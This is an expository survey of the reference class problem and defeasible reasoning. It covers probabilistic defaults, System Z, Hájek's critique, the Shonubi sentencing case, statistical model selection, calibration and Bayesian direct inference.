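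David Makinson also raised a more basic objection in 1994, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* reports. The results depend on whether a piece of information is written as its own link or merely follows from other links. In ordinary reasoning, writing down something that already follows should not change what else follows. Suppose that birds in a zoo's polar house are normally penguins, and that penguins are birds that do not fly, though birds in general do. The network supports the conclusion that birds in the polar house normally do not fly. Polly is a bird there but not a penguin. The only path from Polly to flightlessness goes through "penguin", so the network supports the conclusion that Polly flies. But if "birds in the polar house normally do not fly" is added as its own link, it applies directly to Polly and is more specific than "birds fly", so the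 conclusion changes to "Polly does not fly".

### Defaults as high probabilities

Spohn complained that Pollock had no independent standard for his rules, and the encyclopedia points out that this complaint applies equally to default logic and inheritance networks. One way to answer it is to derive the priority of specific defaults from principles that people already accept. The philosopher Ernest Adams and the computer scientist Judea Pearl treated a default as a statement of high conditional probability. "Birds fly" then means that the probability that something flies, given that it is a bird, is at least 1 − e, where e is small.

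Assume the following:

P(flies | bird) ≥ 1 − e
P(does not fly | penguin) ≥ 1 − e
P(bird | penguin) ≥ 1 − e

We know that Tweety is a penguin and a bird, so we need the probability of flight given both facts. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(flies | penguin and bird) = P(flies and bird | penguin) / P(bird | penguin).

The numerator can't exceed P(flies | penguin), which is at most e, because a penguin that flies and is a bird is a penguin that flies. The denominator is at least 1 − e. Therefore

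P(flies | penguin and bird) ≤ e / (1 − e).

If e is 0.01, the probability that Tweety flies is at most 1/99, or about 1 per cent. This upper limit approaches zero as e does. If penguins are birds without exception, the denominator is 1 and the limit is e.

The proof uses only the rules of probability and the requirement to consider both things we know about Tweety. It doesn't need a separate principle of specificity or the assumption that birds fly. That default is about birds as a whole, and it holds even if no penguin flies, provided that penguins are a small enough proportion of birds (at most about 1 per cent if e is 0.01).

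It also explains why a class that is only normally contained in another can take priority over it. Suppose that 90 per cent of students are adults and 20 per cent of students have jobs. Of 100 students, 90 are adults, and at most 20 of those adults have jobs, so no more than about 22 per cent of adult students have jobs. This is true whatever proportion of adults in general have jobs.

In Adams's logic, a conclusion follows if its probability can be brought as close to 1 as we like by making the probabilities of the defaults close enough to 1. Poole objected that "birds fly" does not have a probability that close to 1, because flightless birds are not vanishingly rare. The objection matters little for a single penguin, since the limit holds for any value of e below 1. With e at 0.13, the limit is still only about 15 per cent. The objection is more serious when many defaults apply to one class.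 Poole imagines a list of every kind of bird, each exceptional in some way. For example, emus do not fly, hummingbirds are unusually small, and sandpipers nest on the ground. If there are ten kinds, at least one must make up a tenth of all birds or more, so the default it violates can't be nearly free of exceptions. The defaults therefore can't all have probabilities extremely close to 1, although each is reasonable.

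The derivation also applies only to defaults that behave like high probabilities. Legal rules do not behave this way, and perhaps "birds fly" does not either. So the proof gives Pollock's opponents a justification for specificity, but mostly in cases he had already called statistical.

### Treating all possible worlds as equally likely

A second derivation works with frequencies of any size. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues call it the random-worlds method in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (1996). One starts with a population of fixed size and a list of properties. Each complete way of assigning the properties to the individuals is a possible world. One discards the worlds that conflict with what one knows and treats the rest as equally likely. The degree of belief in a statement is the proportion of the remaining worlds in which it is true. Because the true size of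 the population is usually unknown, one uses the value this proportion approaches as the population grows.

Statistics are treated as approximate frequencies. If exactly 80 per cent of jaundiced patients had hepatitis, the number of jaundiced patients would have to be a multiple of five, which nobody who quotes the figure means to imply. Defaults are treated the same way, so "birds typically fly" means that approximately 100 per cent of birds fly.

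A smaller version of the patient records shows how the preference for specific statistics follows. Suppose ten particular patients out of 100 carry the marker and nine of them recover, while 51 of the other 90 recover. Our patient is one of the ten. Any of the ten could be the one who does not recover, and in each case there are equally many ways for 51 of the other 90 to recover. So our patient recovers in exactly nine tenths of the worlds, and the degree of belief is 0.9. The overall recovery rate, again 60 per cent, makes no difference.

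When one statistic is clearly the right one to use, the method uses it. In the simplest case, all we know about an individual is that it belongs to a certain class, and we know the frequency of some property in that class. The degree of belief that the individual has the property then equals that frequency, whatever the frequencies in wider classes. Tweety is a penguin, and almost no penguins fly, so the degree of belief that Tweety flies is approximately zero. Knowing that all penguins are birds does not change it. Bacchus and colleagues derive both the preference for specific information and the practice of ignoring irrelevant information from more general theorems.

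The main weakness is the assumption that all worlds are equally likely, which makes it impossible to learn from a sample. Suppose we have no statistics, but have seen 99 patients recover. The hundredth patient recovers in exactly half of the worlds that fit these observations, so the degree of belief in that recovery is still 0.5. Carnap had rejected equal weights for this reason. The results can also depend on vocabulary. If the only property is recovery, a patient about whom we know nothing has a 0.5 chance of recovering. If we instead count three possible outcomes, recovering, staying ill and dying, the chance falls to one in three. Bacchus and colleagues acknowledge the importance of learning, but their main concern is the step from known statistics to individuals.

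The problem weakens the case for specific statistics less than it weakens the method as a whole. The argument about the ten patients requires equal weights only for worlds that differ solely in which patient is which. Someone who rejects equal weights for all worlds can therefore still accept 0.9, if they know nothing else that distinguishes this patient from the other nine.

### Penguins without wings

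Penguins are exceptional birds because they do not fly, but they still have wings. A good theory should therefore override "birds fly" for penguins without also overriding "birds have wings". Many theories fail to do this, a failure known as the drowning problem because a single exception "drowns" every default about the class.

The problem arises from an attempt to justify concluding that a green bird flies. If we know only that nearly all birds fly, nothing follows about green birds, because they might be among the rare exceptions. Pearl's System Z allows the conclusion by treating every possibility as no more abnormal than the defaults require. Delgrande and Schaub, in *Compiling Specificity into Approaches to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, explain how it works in the penguin case. "Birds fly" and "birds have wings" form a lower group of defaults, because a bird can conform to both without violating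 any other default. "Penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" form a higher group, because a penguin that conforms to them must violate "birds fly". A possibility has rank 0 if it violates no default, rank 1 if it violates only defaults in the lower group, and rank 2 if it violates any in the higher group.

| What Tweety the penguin might be | Defaults violated | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| A flightless bird with wings | Birds fly | 1 |
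| A flightless bird without wings | Birds fly; birds have wings | 1 |
| A flying bird with wings | Penguins do not fly | 2 |

System Z supports whatever is true in all the possibilities of the lowest rank. Tweety does not fly in either possibility of rank 1, the lowest here, so the specific default overrides the general one. But Tweety has wings in only one of them, so System Z supports no conclusion about wings. This is because violating a second default in the lower group does not raise a possibility's rank.

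Delgrande and Schaub's repair uses System Z only to find the smallest sets of defaults that conflict. "Birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" make up one such set, since removing any of the three ends the conflict. "Birds have wings" is not in the set, so they add an exception for penguins to "birds fly" alone and return the result to default logic. Reiter and Criscuolo would have written the same exception by hand, but here a general procedure produces it. Tan and Pearl (1995), in *Specificity and Inheritance in Default Reasoning*, keep the ranking and add the principle that statements more compatible with the defaults are more believable.

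Two other repairs are conditional entailment, which compares possibilities by the defaults they satisfy, and the maximum-entropy method, which uses the most evenly spread probabilities that the defaults allow. Both let us infer that penguins have wings, but Makinson's objection again applies. Suppose that Swedes are normally tall, that Swedes are normally fair, and that Jon is a short Swede. Under either method, Jon is probably fair. But if we write the same information as one default, "Swedes are normally tall and fair", Jon violates the whole default, and nothing follows about his colouring.

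Some philosophers doubt that the drowning problem needs a general solution. Suppose that birds normally have strong forelimb muscles, and Tweety is a bird that does not fly. It would be rash to conclude that Tweety has strong forelimb muscles, because weak ones might be why it does not fly. The probabilities support this caution, because if 99 per cent of 10,000 birds have some feature, the hundred that lack it could be all the penguins. Penguins do have wings, but we know this from what we know about penguins in particular, since it does not follow from the fact that nearly all birds have them.

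## The view that no reference class is the right one

Reichenbach, Hempel and Pollock each proposed a way to choose among the classes to which an individual belongs. The philosopher Alan Hájek doubts that any class is the right one. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), he separates two problems. The metaphysical problem is what the probability is that John Smith will live another eleven years. The epistemological problem is which probability an insurer should rely on when deciding what to charge him. Hájek thinks he can dissolve the first but concedes that the second remains.

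Most philosophers treat the problem as an objection to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. A frequency is always a frequency in some class, so a frequentist can't give Smith's probability of survival until someone specifies a class. Many regard this as fatal to frequentism, but Hájek argues that the main alternatives face the same difficulty.

### The problem for other accounts of probability

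The classical account, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, defines probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases. The result depends on how we sort the possibilities into cases. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and we want the probability that the next cube's sides are at most half a metre long. If we treat equal ranges of length as equally possible, the answer is 1/2. If we treat equal ranges of volume as equally possible, it is 1/8, because a half-metre cube has an eighth of the volume of a one-metre cube. Length and volume both describe the same cube, and the classical account doesn't determine which to use.

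In Carnap's logical account, recovery has a probability only relative to some evidence, so the logic contains no single probability of recovery. The requirement of total evidence, which selects the evidence to use, is not part of the logic.

Propensity theories say that a probability is a physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. In Karl Popper's version, the set-up must be repeatable, so we have to decide what would count as repeating it. Jane Jones's treatment can be described as giving penicillin to someone with a streptococcal infection, which has a strong tendency to produce a quick recovery, or as giving it to someone with a resistant strain, which does not.

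Subjective theories identify probabilities with a person's degrees of belief. If these only have to be coherent, a doctor needs no reference class and may give the patient with the marker any chance of recovery from 0 to 1. Subjectivists who find this too permissive can require beliefs to match known frequencies or physical chances. But then they must say which frequencies, or which descriptions of the set-up, to use, so they face the reference class problem again.

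Some versions of these theories avoid the reference class problem, such as purely coherent degrees of belief and propensities that depend on the complete state of the world at the time. The complete state includes every description of the event, so there is no reference class to choose. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave it obscure why a probability should guide what anyone believes or does. A complete state of the world never recurs, so nobody can measure its propensities by repeating it, and a coherent set of beliefs can fit experience very badly. He concludes that the problem affects every account informative enough to constrain our reasoning. He examined the existing accounts one at a time, so a new account could in principle avoid the problem.

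### Making conditional probability basic

Hájek answers the metaphysical problem by arguing that John Smith has no single, unqualified probability of survival. He has one probability given that he is fifty and another given that he is consumptive. These do not conflict, just as the distance from Paris to London does not conflict with the distance from Paris to Rome.

Hájek treats conditional probability as basic, whereas textbooks usually define it as a ratio of unconditional probabilities. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that someone tosses it, is 1/2, even if there is no definite probability that anyone will toss it. The ratio 0.09/0.1 for patients with the marker is not a counterexample, because both numbers are themselves conditional on someone drawing a file at random from the thousand.

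The doctor still has to decide whether to act on 0.6 or 0.9. Reichenbach's rule is meant to settle such questions, but Hájek objects that it gives no threshold for reliability. Statistics can be more or less unreliable, either because there are too few cases or because of how someone collected them. The rule also requires one class to be narrower than all the others, but neither of Jones's age bands contains the other. These objections show that the rule often fails to select a class, but they cast little doubt on 0.9, because the patients with the marker are a subset of the thousand and their records are complete.

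Switching from one interpretation of probability to another does not help either. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes this point in reply to a proposal that probabilities for individual cases are degrees of belief rather than propensities. On either interpretation, the difficulty is determining which objective facts should constrain what people believe.

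### United States v. Shonubi

A much-discussed American case shows what can depend on the answer. In December 1991, Charles Shonubi flew from Lagos to New York, where customs officers detained him and he passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. According to *United States v. Shonubi* (Cardamone 1993), he was a Nigerian citizen who earned $12,000 a year as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge. His work records showed absences for eight trips to Nigeria in about fifteen months, though his passport recorded only five. The courts concluded that he had smuggled heroin on all eight, but nobody knew how much he had carried on the first seven.

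The federal sentencing guidelines based the sentence on the total quantity, including heroin from uncharged trips. For someone with no criminal record, 400 to 700 grams meant 78 to 97 months in prison, and 3 to 10 kilograms meant 151 to 188 months. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to get 3,419.2 grams and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months.

The appeal court set the sentence aside in 1993. Judge Cardamone accepted that Shonubi had smuggled heroin on each trip, but found no proof that he had carried 427.4 grams every time. The court required "specific evidence" of the quantity, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony. It also ordered a heavier penalty because he had lied at his trial.

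Weinstein then heard several experts. *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997) summarizes their estimates. The government's expert, David Boyum, had the weights carried by 117 Nigerian couriers arrested at the same airport over the same period, which averaged 432.1 grams. He had a computer draw seven of these weights at random and add them up, and repeat this 100,000 times. David Schum, a member of a court-appointed panel, put a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons, thought about swallowing them, and concluded that couriers must learn to carry more over time. He assumed that Shonubi had started with the smallest load among the 117 and worked up to 427.4 grams.

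| Method | Estimated total for eight trips |
|---|---|
| Last load multiplied by eight | 3,419 g |
| Boyum's simulation: 75% likely to exceed | 3,140 g |
| Boyum's simulation: 99% likely to reach | 2,518 g |
| Weinstein's own cautious estimate | 2,110 g |
| Schum's panel, steady increase in loads | 1,930 g |
| Schum's panel, slower increase | 1,479 g |

Boyum's figures were for the seven earlier trips, so the table adds the 427.4 grams from the last one. Weinstein made his own estimate by multiplying a low guess at each trip's load by the probability that the trip had involved heroin, which he set at values from 65 per cent for the first trip to 99 per cent for the last. If he counted only the two trips with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the total fell to 752 grams. He found that Shonubi had carried between one and three kilograms. With the added penalty for lying, the sentence was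 again 151 months.

The second appeal ended the case in 1997. Newman allowed that the couriers' records "arguably provided some basis for an estimate", but held that they were evidence of what 117 other people had done. He thought stricter evidence was needed because the guidelines punished uncharged conduct as severely as conduct that had led to a conviction. He ordered a sentence based on 427.4 grams alone, with the increase for lying, and Shonubi received 97 months. Weinstein (1997), in *United States v. Shonubi*, welcomed the shorter sentence but objected to the reasoning. Federal rules generally admit any evidence that makes a relevant fact more or less probable, and he found no basis in them for a special category of "specific" evidence.

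The appeal court's figure makes sense only as a legal safeguard. As an estimate of what Shonubi carried, it would mean that he brought in nothing on seven trips the same court had accepted were for smuggling.

### Couriers, toll collectors and trips without an arrest

The philosopher Mark Colyvan, with Helen Regan and Scott Ferson, used the case in 2001 to criticize reliance on reference classes in court. Shonubi belonged to the class of heroin couriers arrested at the airport, but also to the class of toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, and they asked why the court should use one class and not the other. They approved of Newman's decision. The legal scholar Peter Tillers pointed out in *Are You Burdened by Your Reference Classes?* (2004) that Weinstein had used the statistics only in deciding Shonubi's punishment. A jury had already convicted him.

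The court should ignore toll collectors because we know of a relevant difference between Shonubi and the rest of that class. He smuggled heroin, and presumably very few of them do. Choosing among classes of smugglers is harder. All 117 records came from trips that ended in an arrest, but Shonubi wasn't arrested on any of his seven earlier trips, so those trips don't belong to the class that the records describe. The records are useful only if couriers who escape detection carry similar loads.

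The defence's statistician, Michael Finkelstein, argued that the records might contain too many experienced couriers with heavy loads. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains, smugglers may carry more as they gain experience, and larger loads may be easier to detect. Weinstein replied that beginners practise by swallowing grapes and are more likely than experienced couriers to be caught. The records did not show how many trips each courier had made, so nobody could test either argument.

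Finkelstein also explained why the estimate for the last trip was more reliable. The 427.4 grams was itself an extrapolation, because a chemist had weighed the heroin in only four of the 103 balloons. But the chemist had picked those four at random, and the 117 couriers were not a random sample of all couriers.

Statisticians who later reanalysed the data found that a few unusually heavy loads had a large effect on whether the total exceeded three kilograms. The total exceeded one kilogram even on the assumptions most favourable to Shonubi. If his sentence had depended only on the one-kilogram threshold, the court could have avoided choosing between assumptions. Experts on DNA evidence often take a similar approach. In a Florida murder case, one expert reported how common a DNA profile was in three ethnic groups, because the killer could have come from any of them. This approach works only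 if all the figures support the same decision, which they may not when a profile is rare in one group and common in another.

### Choosing a class by comparing statistical models

The law professor Edward Cheng thinks that statisticians already have a method for choosing. In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), he notes that if no principle favours one class over another, people can manipulate statistics by choosing convenient classes. His proposal is to treat the choice of a class as the choice of a statistical model. A model with very broad classes misses real differences, while one with very narrow classes treats accidents in the data as real differences. Statisticians measure this trade-off in several ways, of which the best known is Akaike's information criterion, or AIC:

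AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and L is the probability of the data under the model with its best-fitting estimates. Lower scores are better, so an extra class has to improve the fit enough to offset the extra estimate.

For the thousand patients, a model with a single recovery rate of 0.6 has an AIC of 1,348.0. Using separate rates for patients with and without the marker lowers the AIC to 1,300.6, so the marker is worth including. Now suppose that, among the patients with the marker, 46 of the 50 with even file numbers recovered and 44 of the 50 with odd ones did. Giving these two groups separate rates improves the fit slightly, but the penalty for the extra estimate raises the AIC to 1,302.2. AIC therefore favours ignoring the file numbers, whereas Salmon's test of relevance left that decision to judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia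 of Philosophy observes that, in Shonubi's case, a model based on toll collectors would clearly do worse than one based on Nigerian couriers at the airport.

The philosopher James Franklin is similarly optimistic. In *The Objective Bayesian Conceptualisation of Proof and Reference Class Problems* (2011), he holds that research on which features of the data help to predict an outcome has solved the problem. On his view, the right class combines all the statistically relevant features. For Shonubi, these include being a courier and travelling to that airport, but his work as a toll collector is irrelevant.

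Both proposals can compare only recorded features. The most important question about Shonubi was whether a courier's first trips differ from later ones, and no criterion could settle this without data on earlier trips. The criteria can also disagree. If 48 patients with even file numbers and 42 with odd ones had recovered, AIC would favour separate rates. The Bayesian information criterion, another common measure, would not, because with a thousand patients it adds about 6.9 for each extra estimate, while AIC adds 2. Someone who wants a particular answer may therefore still get it by choosing the criterion, though they have much less freedom than someone who can pick any class.

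Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, objects to all statistical solutions, using an example from L. Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people watch a rodeo, only 499 of them have paid, and there are no tickets or witnesses. The probability that any given spectator did not pay is 0.501, which is just enough to win a civil case if the standard of proof is a probability above one half. But the organizers could use the same evidence against everyone, including the 499 who paid. Kotsoglou argues that a statistic about a class can never single out one of its members, however well we choose the class. Whether courts should demand specific evidence is then a political question about respect for individuals, and science can't settle it. (Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, agree that purely statistical tools cannot solve the problem for a single individual.)

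The rodeo example has the same structure as the lottery in which every ticket will probably lose. It is a good reason not to move from a probability of 0.501 to a verdict against each spectator, but not a reason to give any spectator a different probability. Cheng's proposal is about which figure to use as an estimate, so a court can accept his method and still require something more before it punishes anyone.

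### Calibrated risk scores

Similar questions arise about algorithms that give people risk scores, such as a score for how likely someone is to commit a crime. Scores are calibrated if, among the people who receive a score of r, the proportion with the outcome is r. They are calibrated within groups if this also holds separately in each of certain groups, for example among men and among women:

P(outcome | score = r and group = d) = r.

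Many writers on fairness value calibration within groups because they think it makes a score mean the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that it doesn't, because each person belongs to many groups. Calibration within some of them shows what a person's score means only if those are the right groups for interpreting it, and defenders of calibration have assumed without argument that they are.

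Suppose an algorithm gives each of the thousand patients in the records a 0.6 chance of recovery. The score is calibrated for patients with even file numbers and for patients with odd ones, since 300 of 500 recover in each group. But a patient with the marker and an even file number belongs to one group for which 0.6 is accurate and another for which it is far too low. Calibration by file number therefore gives the doctor no reason to accept 0.6 as that patient's chance of recovery.

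Hu shows that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within every group. For any other predictor, the people it is wrong about form a group in which its scores are not calibrated. For example, everyone in the group of patients who recover has recovered, so scores of 0.6 and 0.9 are both too low for that group.

Defenders of calibration could reply that such groups are artificial, since nobody can pick out their members before knowing the outcomes. This is a fair objection to requiring calibration within every group, but it does not defend the claim about meaning, because the marker is an ordinary medical fact that a doctor can know in advance. Scores that are calibrated for other groups can still be badly wrong for patients who have it.

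### Probabilities as the outputs of prediction methods

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method. Such a method describes a situation using only some of the available information, then turns the description into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 per cent risk of breast cancer, they presumably described her as a woman with a certain genetic mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Other doctors might have used other categories. Even the probability of 1/20 for each face of a twenty-sided die depends on describing the die as fair and ignoring the details of the throw. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used such details to predict roulette better.

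If this view is right, a reference class is part of a predictive method that someone has chosen. No class would then give Jolie's true risk, because she would have no true risk independent of all such methods. This view goes further than Hájek's, which makes probabilities relative to conditions but not to anyone's way of predicting.

Höltgen still thinks that some predictions are more useful than others, and explains this through a broader notion of calibration. Predictions are calibrated for a set of events if they add up to the number of those events that occur:

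Σ pᵢ = Σ yᵢ,

where pᵢ is the prediction for event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. This says how many events will occur without saying which. Höltgen proves that if predictions are calibrated for each set of events with the same payoff, then the total payoff they lead someone to expect is the total that person receives.

Giving all thousand patients a 0.6 chance of recovery is calibrated for the thousand, because the predictions add up to 600, the number who recover. Giving 0.9 to the patients with the marker and 0.567 to the others also adds up to 600. If the doctor takes the bet that costs 70 and pays 100 only on the hundred patients with the marker, she would expect to lose 1,000 using 0.6 and to make 2,000 using 0.9. She would in fact make 2,000. She therefore has a reason to use 0.9 for these patients even if it is not any patient's true probability.

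This requires much less than calibration within every group, since the predictions only have to add up correctly for the events at stake. But someone choosing a method usually has to judge in advance whether it will be calibrated, and for this Höltgen relies on ordinary inductive reasoning from past cases. Boyum's figures would have been useful in this sense if they were calibrated for trips without an arrest, but nobody in the courtroom could check that. The account also explains the value of 0.9 only over a set of bets. If the set contains a single patient, the only calibrated prediction is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not, and the doctor doesn't know which.

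## Whether total evidence justifies preferring narrower classes

The doctor knows four facts that bear on whether the patient with the marker will recover: the patient is one of the hundred who have it, those hundred belong to the thousand, 60 per cent of the thousand recover, and 90 per cent of the hundred do. Under Carnap's requirement, she must condition on all four. Her new probability that the patient recovers then equals her prior probability of recovery on the supposition that all four are true. Thorn pointed out in 2017 that Carnap's rule does not require this prior probability to be 0.9.

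Suppose the doctor's probability that the patient will recover was 0.6, because she has a hunch that he is unlucky and gives him a 40 per cent chance of being one of the ten with the marker who do not recover. Her hunch violates no axiom of probability. When she conditions on everything she knows, as Carnap asks, she gets 0.6. Pollock called his subproperty defeater a kind of total evidence requirement. Thorn allows that it may be one, but argues that the arguments for using all one's evidence do not carry over to the preference for narrower classes. Good's theorem, for instance, takes the doctor's probabilities as given.

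### The missing premise

What the doctor lacks is a premise that connects known frequencies to prior probabilities. In *Defeasible Conditionalization*, Thorn writes it as two constraints:

P(c ∈ T | c ∈ R and freq(T|R) = r) = r

P(c ∈ T | c ∈ R′ and R′ ⊂ R and freq(T|R) = r and freq(T|R′) = s) = s

The first constraint is direct inference, stated as a rule about priors. The second adds a narrower class R′ and sets the probability to the frequency in that class. Someone who accepts both has a reason to say 0.6 that uses part of the evidence and a reason to say 0.9 that uses more of it. Thorn's system favours the inference that takes account of more evidence, so it selects 0.9. Total evidence therefore decides between the two constraints, but the preference for the narrower class is already built into the second. A doctor whose version of the second constraint set the probability to r instead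 of s would use just as much evidence and say 0.6.

The arithmetic of averages gives one reason to accept the second constraint. Suppose the doctor has the files of all hundred patients with the marker and knows that exactly 90 of them recovered. If her probabilities for the hundred patients are coherent, they must add up to the number of recoveries she expects, which is 90. She can give one patient 0.6 only by giving the others slightly more than 0.9 on average. If she sees no difference among them and gives them all the same probability, it has to be 0.9. A doctor who gave each of them 0.6 would think 60 a fair price for a bet that pays 100 if the patient recovered. If she sold one such bet on each patient, she would take in 6,000 and pay out 9,000, a loss she could have worked out beforehand.

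So the missing premise can be as modest as giving the same probability to people one cannot tell apart. The random-worlds method relies on this idea when it treats the patients with the marker as interchangeable. The idea is hard to reject, but neither Carnap's rule nor the probability axioms contain it.

### Whether Bayesians can supply it

Bayesians hold that degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms and that people should update them by conditioning. Those who ask for nothing more than coherence have to let the doctor keep her hunch. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, argues that Bayesians who do ask for more cannot get it from Reichenbach's rule. His example is a 21-year-old called Cheesewright. Suppose we know that 17 per cent of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, and that 97 per cent of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis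 do. The rule seems to give these answers:

| What we know about Cheesewright | Probability of a cough |
|---|---|
| He is 21 | 0.17 |
| He is 21 and has tuberculosis | 0.97 |
| He is 21 and does not have tuberculosis | 0.17 |

The last answer looks right because we have no figure for 21-year-olds without tuberculosis, which leaves 21-year-olds as the narrowest class with statistics. But if all three answers come from one set of prior probabilities, the first must be an average of the other two, weighted by the probability s that Cheesewright has tuberculosis:

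0.17 = 0.97s + 0.17(1 − s).

This holds only if s is 0, and someone who has no idea whether he has tuberculosis should not rule it out.

The last answer is the obvious one to give up. If 21-year-olds with tuberculosis cough more than 21-year-olds in general, those without it must cough less, so the probability should be somewhat below 0.17. Williamson sees the appeal of this but thinks it would allow a "mischief maker" to block any direct inference. To stop you from using 0.17, the mischief maker need only tell you, truthfully, that certain features make coughs more likely and that Cheesewright lacks at least one of them. Such features always exist, and you would then know that he belongs to a class with a rate below 0.17, but not how far below. Giving up the first answer would be no better, because a statistic about 21-year-olds with COVID-19 would then block the inference even if you had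 no idea whether Cheesewright had COVID-19.

The trick is much less convincing once we consider how the mischief maker chose the features. Nearly everyone lacks something that makes coughs more likely. If he could have found such a feature for almost any 21-year-old, then finding one for Cheesewright gives us almost no information about him, and the probability should hardly move. If he had chosen tuberculosis first and then checked whether Cheesewright had it, a negative result would be real evidence, and the probability should fall by an amount that depends on how common tuberculosis is.

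The contradiction never arises for the doctor with complete records, because she also has the rate for patients without the marker, and a single coherent set of probabilities agrees with all three rates. Williamson's argument counts against a Bayesian who applies the rate for a wide class to a part of it that cannot have that rate. His broader complaint is that, although Bayesians can calculate Cheesewright's probability as an average over all the narrower classes he might belong to, coherence lets them weight those classes as they like and so arrive at any number. The doctor's hunch depends on the same freedom, and excluding it requires something like equal treatment of indistinguishable people.

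### Information that interferes with a known chance

Bayesians often start from chances instead of frequencies. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1980 that someone who is sure that an event has a chance of x should believe to degree x that it will happen, provided their other evidence is admissible. Roughly, admissible evidence bears on the event only through its chance. A tip from a reliable fortune-teller would be inadmissible. In *Admissibility Troubles for Bayesian Direct Inference Principles*, Wallmann and Hawthorne (2018) show that much more ordinary information can also be inadmissible.

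In their example, Maria is watching a dice game and knows that the chance of a seven on the next throw is 1/6. John promises to buy her dinner if, and only if, the throw is a seven. Suppose that before the promise she thought he was only 10 per cent likely to buy dinner, whatever the throw. The probability of a seven and a dinner was then 1/60, and the probability of neither was 45/60. If what she learns from the promise is that one of these two combinations will occur, her new probability for a seven is 1/46, or about 2 per cent, even though John's offer seems to have no bearing on the dice. It would have stayed at 1/6 only if she had thought dinner exactly 50 per cent likely.

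Wallmann and Hawthorne also describe a solution. John will wait for the throw and then keep his word, so Maria has learned that the dice will determine whether he pays. He is just as likely to keep that promise if the dice show seven as if they do not, so learning of it leaves the probability of a seven at 1/6. The calculation that gives 1/46 fits a different situation, in which the dice were thrown yesterday and a friend who knows what happened tells Maria only that either there was a seven and John paid for dinner, or neither happened. If John rarely pays, she should then conclude that there was probably no seven.

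Williamson gives a similar case that bears directly on narrower classes. Suppose that rain follows 70 per cent of days exactly like today, and that a certain cancer returns in 30 per cent of all vertebrates that have had it, including Fred. We then learn that either it will rain tomorrow and Fred's cancer will return, or neither will happen. However the two events are related, coherent probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 make "both" and "neither" equally likely, so the probability of rain becomes exactly 0.5. Williamson thinks we should be allowed to keep it above 0.5, because the figure for rain comes from a far narrower class. His case shows a real limitation of conditioning, which uses only the number 0.3, whether that number rests on excellent statistics or on a crude average over all vertebrates.

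Wallmann and Hawthorne, who wrote the dice example, disagree about a further case, which is close to the doctor's. Suppose she has not seen a patient's blood test but thinks it 50 per cent likely that he has the marker. Her probability that he recovers must then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.567, or about 0.73, although the only class she knows he belongs to has a rate of 0.6. Wallmann would give up Bayesian direct inference because he finds it too implausible that a statistic about a narrower class should displace the general one before anyone has shown that the patient is in that class. Hawthorne accepts the result, and on the view he prefers, the general figure no longer applies once we know a more specific one.

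Hawthorne seems to be right if the doctor has a reason to give the patient a 50 per cent chance of having the marker, such as a close relative who has it. She would then be ignoring evidence if she stayed at 0.6. If she has only a gut feeling, her mistake is relying on it. A tenth of the thousand patients have the marker, and as far as she can tell this patient is like the rest, so she should have given him a 10 per cent chance of having it, which brings his probability of recovery back to 0.6.

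In *The ubiquitous defeaters*, Gyenis and Wroński (2019) first replied to Wallmann and Hawthorne that interference of this kind is common in ordinary probability models and no cause for alarm. In their revised version, *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* (2020), they take the opposite view and show that the problem persists in Haim Gaifman's richer framework, which has explicit propositions about probabilities. More recently, in *Formal consistency of the principal principle revisited*, Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025) have shown that coherent probabilities can satisfy Lewis's principle. They attribute the problem to the usual test of admissibility, which requires admissible evidence to leave the probability unchanged.

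Two dice show how strict that test is. On a fair six-sided die, the chance of a 4 or a 5 is 1/3, and it is still 1/3 given that the number is odd. On a fair five-sided die, the chance is 2/5, and no informative fact about the result leaves it at 2/5, because no smaller set of faces contains 4 and 5 in that proportion. Wroński and colleagues conclude that Lewis's followers must either rethink admissibility or drop it. This result is a problem for anyone who wants a general definition of irrelevant evidence, but the doctor doesn't need one. She can use the rate of 0.9 as long as nothing else in the file gives her a reason to distinguish this patient from the other ninety-nine.

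### Williamson's objective Bayesian alternative

Williamson escapes the contradiction about Cheesewright by giving up conditioning as a general rule. In standard Bayesianism, one set of prior probabilities determines what a person should believe on any body of evidence. In his version, each body of evidence fixes its own probabilities, subject to three norms. The probabilities must be coherent, and they must fit what the evidence implies about the frequency in the narrowest class for which it sets real limits, unless there is more pertinent information. Within those constraints, they should be as noncommittal as possible, which for a single yes-or-no question means as close as possible to 0.5. If the doctor knew only that between 80 and 95 per cent of patients with the marker recover, she would adopt 0.8.

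Williamson defends each norm as a way of avoiding a kind of loss. Incoherent people can lose whatever happens, people who ignore frequencies can expect to lose in the long run, and people who commit themselves further than their evidence warrants risk a larger loss in the worst case. He concedes that his account does not settle how to infer frequencies from data, or when other information should override a frequency.

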